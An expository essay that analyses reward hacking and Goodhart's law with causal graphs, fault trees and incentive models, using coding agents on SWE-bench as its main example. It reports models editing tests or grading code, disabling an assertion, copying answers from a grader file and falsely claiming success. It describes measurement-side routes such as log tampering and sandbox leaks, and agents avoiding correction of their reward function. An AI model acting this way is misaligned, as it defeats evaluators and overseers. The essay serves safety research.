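# Do the ways to raise a measure without achieving its goal outnumber the ways that achieve it?

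## What a measured quantity depends on besides the goal

A measured quantity, or proxy, is a number or verdict that people reward or optimize in place of a goal they cannot easily observe. Schools reward test scores because nobody can observe learning directly. AI developers reward training scores because nobody can check everything a model produces by hand. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control, and "Goodhart's law" now refers to all cases in which a proxy stops tracking its goal. In machine learning the usual term is reward hacking, which means that a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

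A score depends on progress toward the goal, but also on sensors, files, scripts and people, and a change in any of these can move the score without affecting progress toward the goal. One could argue that most ways of raising the score may therefore bypass the goal, and that a system that searches hard for a high score will probably end up using one of them. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what one counts.

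### From a correct program to a reported score

Take a coding agent, that is, a language model that can edit files and run commands. Its developer wants it to repair a fault in a piece of software and rewards it with a score. The intended outcome is a correct program. The score comes at the far end of a chain:

correct program → test results → log → verdict → reported score

A test runner tries the agent's program on cases with known answers and writes the results to a text log. A grading script searches the log for passes and failures and turns them into a verdict. A last step passes the verdict on as the score. Researchers have found faults at each of these steps.

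Test results depend on how good the tests are. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real faults from open-source software, judges an agent's repair (a "patch") by running tests on it. In *UTBoost* (2025), additional machine-generated tests exposed 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches in the benchmark's Lite version were wrong, as were 92 of 584 in its Verified version. These shares cover only tasks with weak tests, so the share across the whole benchmark is lower. Tests can also reject working programs, so an agent can do what the developer wants and get no credit. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of tasks that models often failed, about a quarter of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests of this kind.

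Reviewers sometimes cannot tell whether a program is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a 2026 audit, describes a manual check of 77 suspicious patches that had passed their tests. The reviewers judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

The log depends on the environment in which the tests run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, point out that SWE-bench's evaluator accepts test output from a container that also runs the agent's code, so a submission can influence the record of its own tests. The weak point between the log and the verdict is the parser, the part of the grading script that reads the log. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that repairs to the parser alone changed the recorded outcome of 64 patches in the Lite version and 79 in the Verified version (the versions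 share tasks, so the figures cannot be added). Those errors occurred without any agent exploiting the parser, but agents do exploit this part of the chain. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

The last arrow matters most when a person relies on the agent's own report. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, separates interference with the test machinery from final messages that claim tests passed when the visible record contains no passing run. It does not treat such messages as conclusive evidence of reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites an analysis by the research organization Transluce that found high rates of false claims of success in real coding sessions.

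### Parents, ancestors and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing of dependencies like these. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y directly, not through any other variable in the graph. X is then a parent of Y. If X affects Y only through a chain of several arrows, X is a more remote ancestor. In the chain above, the verdict is a parent of the reported score, and the correctness of the program is an ancestor four arrows away.

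Each step in the chain also depends on something the chain leaves out. The test results depend on the choice of tests, the log on the test environment, the verdict on the grading script, and the score on whatever transmits the verdict. With these added to the diagram, the reported score has two direct causes, the verdict and the means of transmitting it, and correctness affects the score only indirectly. Something similar is true wherever a recorded signal stands in for a goal that is hard to observe.

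The number of steps between the outcome and the measure depends partly on how the causal graph is drawn. Somebody who groups the log, script and reporting step together as "the grader" gets a much shorter chain without changing anything in the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which extends causal graphs with an agent's decisions and objectives, stresses that the absence of a directed path from X to Y rules out an influence, while the presence of a path only allows one. The probability distribution that relates Y to its parents may not depend on X.

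To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside. The arrows into it then no longer matter, while everything downstream still responds. This is where observing a high score and causing one come apart. Suppose that 40 of 100 submitted programs are correct, that all the correct ones pass, and that six of the 60 wrong ones pass as well. Then 46 programs pass and 40 of those are correct, so a pass means an 87% chance of a correct program. Now suppose the agent sets every verdict to "pass", whatever the log contains. All 100 programs pass, and 40 are correct. In the usual notation, where "do" marks an intervention:

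P(correct | verdict = pass) = 0.87

P(correct | do(verdict = pass)) = 0.40

The lower figure is just the share of correct programs among all submissions. The verdict no longer carries any information about the program, although no program has become worse.

### Causal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts proxy failures into four types. The example above is of the causal type. Two of the others, regressional and extremal, need no intervention. In regressional Goodhart, the metric M is the goal G plus noise, so selecting for high M selects for lucky noise as well as real success. The six wrong programs that passed honest tests are an example. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals may use any of the other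 mechanisms.

Causal Goodhart requires somebody to act on the system. If the action raises the proxy through a mechanism that does not involve the goal, the correlation between the two breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. The first is the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register or an agent overwrites its verdict. The second is an intermediary, a variable on the path from goal to metric such as the log, and fixing it makes goal and metric independent. The third is a shared cause, and intervening there is milder. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills affects the results of two different tests at once, and the correlation between them falls because only their other causes still vary. Pupils may still end up better off, so this kind of intervention need not bypass the goal.

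Manheim and Garrabrant's idea of an ignored additional cause is the most useful part of the paper for the coding agent. In their simple model, the metric follows a normal distribution centred on X + Goal, where X is anything else that moves the metric, so a unit of X raises the metric as much as a unit of the goal does. A designer can ignore X as long as it stays constant, as a grading script does when nobody touches it. But once the designer rewards an agent for the metric, the agent gains from finding an X that it can change. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

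Causal Goodhart explains why a change on the measurement side can ruin a proxy, but the explanation needs only one X that can be changed. Manheim and Garrabrant do not count how many such changes there are.

### Tampering and gaming

An outcome route raises the measured quantity by bringing about the intended outcome, and a measurement-side route raises it without doing so. One kind of measurement-side route is tampering, which alters the measuring apparatus, its inputs or its records, as when an agent rewrites the grading script. Another is gaming, which leaves the apparatus intact and exploits cases it scores wrongly. For example, if the task is to write a function that adds two numbers and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, an agent can pass by submitting a function that doubles the first number.

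Researchers draw the line between gaming and tampering in different places. The doubling function comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), whose collection of tampering datasets includes wrong programs that pass all their tests. They acknowledge in their glossary that measurement tampering can count as either, depending on how the developers wrote the reward down. Faking the appearance of a diamond in a vault is gaming if the written reward is for the appearance, and tampering if it is for the diamond itself.

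Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering more strictly, as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and exclude gaming from it. Yet they classify tampering with a reward function's inputs as a type of gaming. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and environment define a task jointly.

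Evaluators tend to care less about the mechanism. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "grader gaming" for any exploit of a gap in the scoring. One of CAISI's cases comes close to tampering. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion, a built-in check, fail under certain conditions, and it disabled the assertion instead. This is still gaming because the assertion belonged to the program under repair and the model didn't touch the grader.

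Another disagreement, over how to define reward hacking, affects the counts more. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by the act, so an agent that edits the tests against the rules has hacked even if its answer is right. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large service log. It found one of the grader's files that already contained them and gave a correct answer by copying them.

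Whether o3 took a measurement-side route depends on what the developer wanted. o3 produced the identifiers, which is enough for a developer who needed them but doesn't show whether the model can analyse logs. For evaluations, CAISI's *Background* decides this by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. An exploit rate, the share of runs in which an agent exploits the evaluation, can therefore be higher than the share in which the score rose but the intended outcome wasn't achieved.

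### Three claims about numbers

The argument from numbers runs together three claims:

1. More variables lie on the measurement side than on the outcome side.
2. More of the available actions raise the measure without the outcome than with it.
3. An optimizer will usually take a measurement-side route.

The fuller graph suggests that the first is true of the coding agent. Even so, a variable adds useful actions only if the agent can change it and the change lasts until scoring. The test files of SWE-bench Verified are a variable on the measurement side, and CAISI found several models that edited them. The edits didn't raise the models' scores, because the scoring system restores the files before grading. A single variable can also stand for an enormous number of actions. There are endless ways to write a wrong program that passes two weak tests and endless ways to write a correct one, and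 counting the nodes in a graph doesn't show which set is larger.

The step from the second claim to the third fails because an optimizer does not choose its actions at random. Some actions are easier to find or carry out than others, and earlier training makes some more likely from the start. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts and found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. Both DeepSeek models faced the same tasks and shortcuts, so the number of available exploits cannot explain the more than twentyfold gap between them. Thaman attributes the gap to the later stages of training, which differ between the two models in more than one respect.

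Reward hacking rates can also be high. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. A high rate like that would not establish the second claim, since an agent needs only one reliable exploit, however many correct programs it could have written with more effort.

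## Counting routes in a causal graph

Most nodes in the coding agent's graph are on the measurement side, but an agent cannot reach all of them, and some raise the score only in combination with others. Causal influence diagrams help identify which nodes an agent can reach. The best tools for analyzing combinations come from safety engineering, where analysts have long had to list the ways a system can fail.

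### Which variables an agent gains from influencing

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent. Besides ordinary variables, it has decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for what the agent maximizes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses, and its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action) can depend only on that information.

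Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent gains from influencing. One of their examples is a recommender system that picks posts for a user and gets its reward from clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. To see whether the system gains from changing opinions, keep the posts that its best policy would pick, but give the user the opinions that some other choice of posts, d, would have produced. If this swap changes the expected number of clicks, and does so for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For a variable X and a utility U, the condition is

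E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take into account what the agent observes before choosing.

A diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without that path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the swap makes no difference. If there is such a path, the incentive exists under at least one set of relationships between the variables that is consistent with the diagram.

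An agent can't influence many of the causes of its score. The opinions a user held before seeing any posts affect what they click, and a recommender could get more clicks if it could choose those opinions, but no path in the graph leads from its choice of posts to them. SWE-bench Verified's scoring system restores the test files before grading, so an agent's edits to them don't affect its score. Counting every cause on the measurement side therefore overstates how many an agent can use.

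This holds only if the diagram correctly shows what the agent can affect. In some versions of a Super Mario game, certain sequences of moves let the player run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to set its own score. A designer drawing a causal graph of the game would probably have left this route out.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, apply the path test to an agent whose reward depends on observations. A reward function, usually a computer program, turns the observations into a number. The observations depend on the state of the world and on what the paper calls the observation function, which is the relationship between the features that matter for the task and what the camera or other sensor shows. Two paths lead from an action to the reward:

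action → state → observation → reward

action → observation function → observation → reward

The upper path contains the outcome route, and the lower one allows input tampering. What counts as tampering depends on what the designer meant to allow. A robot may turn its head to change what its camera shows, but holding a picture in front of the camera is tampering, even though the camera still shows exactly what is in front of it. The definition therefore refers to the features that matter for the task, not to the whole state of the world.

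For example, in a small grid world, an agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area, and it sees only the four tiles to its upper right. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. To do the task, the agent takes one step up, walks to the right and stops. To get the highest reward, it visits the fake-diamond tile until fake diamonds fill all four positions, then goes to the goal area.

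The diagram has one path for tampering and one for achieving the goal, so the number of paths doesn't explain why tampering earns more reward in this grid. Tampering earns more because the agent can fake four diamonds, while the grid contains only one real diamond.

The paper also describes a reason for the agent not to tamper. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, fake pictures also spoil the agent's own view, which it may need for planning. Separate cameras remove this drawback, so the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Both designs contain the path from action to reward through the observation function.

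Everitt and colleagues warn that a causal diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. For example, if an agent can alter its reward function, the diagram has a path from its actions through that function to the reward. But the agent gains nothing by altering the function if it already gives the maximum reward in every state. A count of paths therefore counts only possible incentives. It also does not measure their relative strength, which *Agent Incentives* lists among the things its graphical results cannot settle.

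### Minimal sufficient sets

A diagram of paths also does not show how causes combine. Three sensors that feed into one reward look the same in the diagram whether any one of them can trigger the reward or all three are needed.

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees to deal with this problem in the 1960s, when they were analysing a ballistic missile. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, surveys the methods that grew out of this work. A fault tree traces the failure of a whole system back to failures of its parts. Gates show whether a failure needs all of its inputs (AND), any one of them (OR), or at least k out of N (voting). The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, which are sets of part failures that bring the system down but would not if any one of them were removed.

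Security researchers use the same idea for deliberate attacks. In an example from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022), a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, or by intercepting transactions and breaking weak encryption. These are the only two minimal combinations of steps. Doing all three steps also works, but it includes steps that the thief doesn't need.

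The event to explain is a high score, and one possible cause is success at the task. A minimal sufficient set is a set of changes that is enough to raise the score but would not be enough if any one were removed. The set that contains only the intended outcome is the outcome route, and sets without the outcome are measurement-side routes.

Suppose that a sensor reports success if the outcome holds or if the agent has tampered with the sensor. Links in a chain work the same way, except that each link after the first responds to the link before it. Write G for the outcome and t1, t2 and so on for tampering with each part. The coding agent's chain had four links, which produced the test results, the log, the verdict and the reported score. Its score is high if

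G or t1 or t2 or t3 or t4

This gives one outcome set and four measurement-side sets. The reported score has only two parents, so counting parents would have given a different answer.

Now take three sensors that must all agree. The score is high if

(G or t1) and (G or t2) and (G or t3)

Picking either G or the tampering in each bracket gives eight ways to satisfy this. Six of them combine G with at least one act of tampering, which is unnecessary because G is enough by itself. That leaves one route that achieves the goal, G alone, and one that doesn't, all three acts of tampering together. The agent can change three measurement-side variables in the graph, but they count as a single route because it has to change all three.

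If two of the three sensors are enough, tampering with any pair works, so there are one outcome set and three measurement-side sets. A component that all three sensors share, such as a common data feed, adds one more measurement-side set in either case, because tampering with it makes all the sensors report success.

The table adds a vote among five sensors. Its last column gives the chance of a high score without the outcome, assuming each part independently goes wrong in 10% of cases.

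| Arrangement | Outcome sets | Measurement-side sets | Parts in the smallest measurement-side set | Chance of false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four links | 1 | 4 | 1 | 34.4% |
| Three sensors, all must agree | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Five sensors, three must agree | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.9% |
| All three must agree, shared component | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10.1% |
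| Two of three must agree, shared component | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12.5% |

The number of sets is a poor guide to how easily the score goes wrong. Going from three voters to five more than triples the measurement-side sets but cuts the chance of false success by more than two thirds. In the design where all three sensors must agree, the shared component adds only one set but makes false success about a hundred times as likely. The percentages describe accidents, and an agent that tampers on purpose does not pick parts at random. Other things being equal, though, it too would find one shared component easier to tamper with than three separate sensors.

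Redundancy therefore helps only to the extent that the sensors are separate. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a part and its spare that come from the same manufacturer and have the same defect. No algorithm can find such a common cause from the fault tree alone, because it depends on facts outside the tree, so experts have to look for it and add it by hand. Likewise, three graders that all read the same log appear in a causal graph as three separate sensors unless someone adds the log to the graph.

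### What the counts assume

These counts assume that tampering always works and only raises a reading. Fault-tree analysts call a system coherent if further failures can never restore it once it has failed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for attacks, which lets a list of minimal sets represent all the successful ones.

Tampering doesn't always behave like this. In the grid with the taped pictures, each of the agent's first four visits to the tile adds a fake object, but a fifth visit removes all the fakes and the agent sees clearly again. Failed attempts can also leave traces that lead a designer to throw out the score.

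A plain list of sets also doesn't record the order of steps, which can matter. If an agent edits a log before the test runner writes to it, the runner may overwrite the edit, although the same edit would have worked a minute later. Some attack trees have a special gate for steps that must happen in sequence.

For the outcome route, the counts assume that achieving the goal always raises the measure. But OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject working programs. If a test can do this, the outcome route requires both a correct program and a test that accepts it. These two conditions still form one set, so the count doesn't reflect that the route is harder to complete.

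### How the count depends on the description

Even if all these assumptions hold, the counts depend on how finely the analyst divides the chain. Suppose the analyst splits the log into a step that writes it and a step that stores it, each open to tampering. The chain now has five links and five measurement-side sets, although the software is the same. Treating the whole apparatus as a single link, "the grader", leaves one such set.

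The outcome node, "correct program", can also be split into its own causes. Suppose the repair requires changes in three places, and four different edits would work in each. Then there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 correct repairs, each a minimal sufficient set of three edits. The chain of four links now has 64 outcome sets instead of one, and still has four measurement-side sets. Someone could restore the majority on the measurement side by listing the wrong programs that pass weak tests, or the different commands that would overwrite a log.

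Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the steps they model. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) describes the basic steps of an attack as the point where the analyst considers the model detailed enough. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to go down to the level where they have good data on failures, and further where parts may share something such as a power supply. The handbook also says that the ways to succeed and the ways to fail are both infinite in theory, but that in practice there are generally more ways to succeed. That remark is about machines rather than scores, but it shows that an imbalance in numbers means little without a fixed rule for what counts as one way.

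The size of a set also depends on how finely the steps are described. Overwriting a grading script is one step in a coarse description and two in a finer one that separates finding the script from getting permission to change it. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies attack trees to recorded hacking campaigns, treats minimal attacks with few steps as the main threats and adds that a system with many minimal attacks may be especially vulnerable. This advice is reasonable for comparing attacks within one tree, where the steps are roughly similar in size, but less helpful for comparing "write a correct program" with "edit the log", because those steps may differ in size.

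Some comparisons hold however the graph is described. One is whether any measurement-side route exists. Splitting a node cannot create a route where there was none, although a closer look may reveal one that the coarser description missed. Comparisons between designs can also hold. Any tampering that makes all three sensors report success also satisfies a rule that requires only two, and a finer description cannot change that.

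The lowest cost of an attack also stays the same when an analyst splits a step, if the costs are divided consistently. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define the cost of an attack as the sum of the costs of its steps. If an analyst splits one act into two alternatives, the lower-cost alternative still costs what the act did before. If the analyst splits it into two necessary steps, they share its cost and the sum stays the same. Probabilities work similarly. If a link that fails in 10% of cases is split into two, each new link has to fail in only about 5.1% of cases to keep the overall rate at 10%.

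Suppose writing a correct program takes ten units of effort and tampering with a sensor takes four. With one sensor, tampering takes less effort. If three sensors must all agree, tampering takes twelve units, so writing a correct program takes less. Yet both designs have one outcome set and one measurement-side set. If the three sensors share a data feed that takes five units to alter, tampering again takes less effort. Listing 64 correct programs instead of one changes none of these comparisons, as long as the easiest still takes ten units.

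The argument from numbers is therefore better when it compares how much effort each route takes than when it counts routes. An optimizer may still not find the route that takes the least effort. A causal graph also doesn't show how much effort each route takes, so that information has to come from another source.

### Designs that remove paths

A designer can avoid the counting problem by removing all measurement-side paths. A diagram can establish that a path is absent, but it can't establish anything else about incentives.

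A simple case is a question-answering system whose answers can influence the events they predict. If such a system forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the forecast come true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses a proposed remedy in which a coin toss decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system is rewarded for accuracy once the true answer is known. The system therefore can't increase its reward by influencing events through its answers.

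For the recommender, *Agent Incentives* proposes a reward based on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, provided the predictions are about the user as they were originally. If the predictions include the effects of earlier posts, the path through the user's opinions comes back.

The reward-tampering paper discusses two more general designs. Current-reward-function optimization, which goes back to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, deals with agents that can alter their own reward function. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and the reward at each future step t comes from the function in force at that step:

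sum of R(state at t; reward function at t)

An agent with the new design, planning at step k, judges all future states by the function it has now:

sum of R(state at t; reward function at k)

A rigged future reward function adds nothing to this sum, so the direct path from tampering to reward is gone.

An indirect path may remain, because the future reward function still affects the agent's future actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function, even from people who want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues show this in another version of the grid. The agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks, and a user will correct the function if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent changes its reward settings so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects both. An agent that plans for its future selves avoids the user and goes on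 collecting rocks. Only an agent that plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions leaves the settings alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

For this last kind of agent, the result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the rewards it gives depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if, for example, other parties could inspect the reward function, since the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that plans for its future selves, the result also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

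Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent the use of fake pictures on the camera lens, because the current reward function would still count the fake diamonds. The paper mentions one remedy that works in principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions as input and rewards only the right ones. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the actions directly.

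Belief-based rewards, proposed by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, are more practical. They depend on the beliefs about the world in the agent's predictive model, not directly on what the camera shows. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still believe the real diamond is where it was, so the fakes need not raise its reward.

This requires three conditions. First, the agent must have no incentive to alter its predictive model. The paper shows that it has none if it plans as if it would keep its present model, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Second, the agent's beliefs must represent progress on the task, which they will do only if observations sometimes reveal that progress. The grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it. Third, the reward function must match the way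 the model encodes beliefs. One model may encode 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function made for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

Reading beliefs correctly is probably the hardest of these conditions. One approach is to train the agent to report its beliefs, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an agent that does so honestly, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators are right, an honest agent would give the same answers and receive the same feedback. Such training may still succeed, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside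 the agent. But a reward based on reported beliefs could have the same weakness as one based on a camera, since the report is another measurement.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove a different group of paths, those that run through later steps. They address plans that need at least two steps, such as blocking a camera and then scoring twice. In their method, the agent maximizes only the reward for its present action, and part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The incentive can return if the overseer's judgement depends on the action's observed results. Even if it doesn't, the agent may still gain from misleading the overseer about the present action, and it may miss good plans that the overseer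 doesn't understand.

None of these designs ensures that the reward function describes the task correctly, and Everitt and colleagues leave that problem open. A coding agent with no incentive to alter its log or its grading script could still pass weak tests without completing the task.

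## Whether the number of routes predicts what an optimizer does

Suppose an analyst sets a rule for counting routes and finds one outcome route and k measurement-side routes. An agent's behavior still depends on how it chooses among them. It could pick a route at random, divide its effort among all of them, choose the one that yields the most reward, or choose the one that takes the least effort, and k matters differently in each case.

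### Four agents facing the same routes

An agent that gives every route the same chance takes the outcome route with probability

1 / (1 + k)

With four measurement-side routes, as in the coding agent's chain, this is 20%. For this agent, the count alone determines the answer, but hardly any agent chooses this way. Even an untrained agent that acts at random picks commands rather than routes, and almost all random strings of commands produce neither a correct program nor a working exploit.

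The second agent can follow several routes at once. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores might spend some hours on the subject, some on past papers and some on guessing techniques. Suppose that a unit of effort raises the score by b on any route, and that effort e on one route costs the agent (c/2)e², so that each further unit on the same route costs more than the one before. With e0 for the effort on the outcome route, the agent maximizes

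b(e0 + e1 + ... + ek) − (c/2)(e0² + e1² + ... + ek²)

One more unit of effort on a route adds b to the score and penalizes the agent by c times the effort already put into that route. The agent therefore stops at e = b/c on every route. Each route then adds b²/c to the score, so the outcome route supplies 1/(1 + k) of the gain, which is again 20% for k = 4.

The fraction is the same as for the random agent, but the random agent achieves the outcome in one case out of five, while the agent that spreads its effort always makes some progress on the outcome, and this progress accounts for a fifth of the rise in the score. Adding measurement-side routes doesn't reduce that progress, because the effort on the outcome route stays at b/c however many others there are. It only increases the part of the rise that doesn't come from progress on the outcome. If the agent instead has a fixed total effort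 E, as a teacher with a fixed number of hours does, an equal split is still best, but the outcome route gets E/(1 + k), so every new way of drilling for the test takes time away from teaching.

Economists call these multitask incentive problems. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for work an employer can measure may draw effort away from work it can't, if the two compete for the worker's attention.

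The result of 1/(1 + k) also depends on all routes being equally productive. If a unit of effort on the outcome route raises the score twice as much as a unit on any of the four others, the agent puts twice as much effort into that route and gains four times as much from it as from each of the others. The outcome route then supplies 4/(4 + 4), or half, of the total gain. Since the gain from a route grows with the square of its productivity, a few productive routes can outweigh many less productive ones.

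*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, examines a related model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy covers only some of the things people value. If all of these things draw on the same limited resources, maximizing the proxy reduces everything it omits to the lowest possible level. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither quantity can be negative, and together they must satisfy 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. Maximizing the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with three units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with two of each. The proxy omits one thing in both cases, so the difference comes from the starting point and from beauty's minimum of zero.

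The third agent is a maximizer, which takes whichever route gives the highest score. It takes a measurement-side route if even one scores higher than the outcome route, and the number of lower-scoring routes doesn't affect its choice. The fake diamonds in the grid world were a higher-scoring route of this kind.

The number of routes can still help someone predict what a maximizer will do when they don't know how each route scores. If the scores were independent draws from the same distribution, every route would be equally likely to score highest. With k routes that miss the goal for each one that achieves it, the top-scoring route would achieve the goal with probability 1/(1 + k). But the score for honest work is rarely a draw from the same distribution, because designers pick measures on which success at the task scores well. Many measures also have a maximum score, such as passing every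 test, which a correct program and a successful exploit both reach. Another factor, such as effort, then determines which one the maximizer chooses.

Something similar happens when the agent selects among many candidates whose score is the goal plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, then among candidates with a given score the goal accounts on average for

variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the error)

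of the score's distance from its average. An error made up of k independent parts, each varying as much as the goal does, brings this to 1/(1 + k) once more. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They find that with normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the goal, although the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates fades to zero. In their other example the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, and large errors tend to go with small values of the goal. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards zero. That example has only one source of error, so how the error behaves at the extremes can matter much more than the number of sources.

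The fourth agent needs only to reach a certain score, and takes the route that costs it least. Additional routes matter to it only if one of them is cheaper than anything already available. Suppose each measurement-side route has an independent 5% chance of costing less than honest work. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^k

This comes to 5% for one route, 64% for 20 routes and 95% for 60. The argument from numbers is strongest here, because any particular exploit is unlikely to be worth the trouble, but a long enough list almost certainly contains one that is. However, the figures depend heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent.

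### When costs move together

Routes through the same system usually share obstacles. Suppose all of a coding agent's measurement-side routes require it to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The difficulty of every route then depends largely on how secure the sandbox is. If the sandbox leaks in 10% of cases, and each route has a 50% chance of being easier than honest work when it leaks and no chance when it doesn't, then each route has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one route is easier than honest work can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are.

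All these comparisons involve the same honest work, so when that work is hard, every exploit looks easier by comparison. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each exploit has a 1% chance of taking less effort than honest work on an easy task and a 9% chance on a hard one. The average is again 5%. Even if the effort each exploit takes is independent of the others, 60 exploits now give a 72% chance that at least one takes less effort than honest work, instead of 95%. The chance is 45% on easy tasks and nearly 100% on hard ones, so experiments that make the honest task harder are informative.

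The table compares these cases and adds one where the routes come in families of 20. Within a family, the effort the routes require rises and falls together, as it might if they were variants of one trick. In every row, each route has a 5% chance of requiring less effort than achieving the goal.

| How the costs are related | 1 route | 20 routes | 60 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 64% | 95% |
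| Half the tasks easy, half hard | 5% | 52% | 72% |
| Families of 20 with shared costs | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| One sandbox that leaks in 10% of cases | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All costs identical | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The difficulties of different routes can also be related in a way that raises the chance that at least one works. If exactly one of 20 passwords opens the grading system, trying all 20 is certain to succeed. More often, though, measurement-side routes probably share obstacles, and 1 − 0.95^k then overstates the risk.

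A shared obstacle affects how a designer can close the easy routes, as well as the total risk. With 60 routes, an average of three are easy in every row of the table. If the routes' difficulties are independent, most systems have a few easy routes, and a designer can close them one by one. In the sandbox example, most systems have none, but when the sandbox leaks, about 30 routes become easy at once. Closing them individually would achieve little until someone repaired the sandbox.

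### Corrupted reward channels

So far the agents have known what each route would bring. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that have to learn this from rewards that may be wrong. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start. Here regret is always an average per time step, so the worst possible value is 1.

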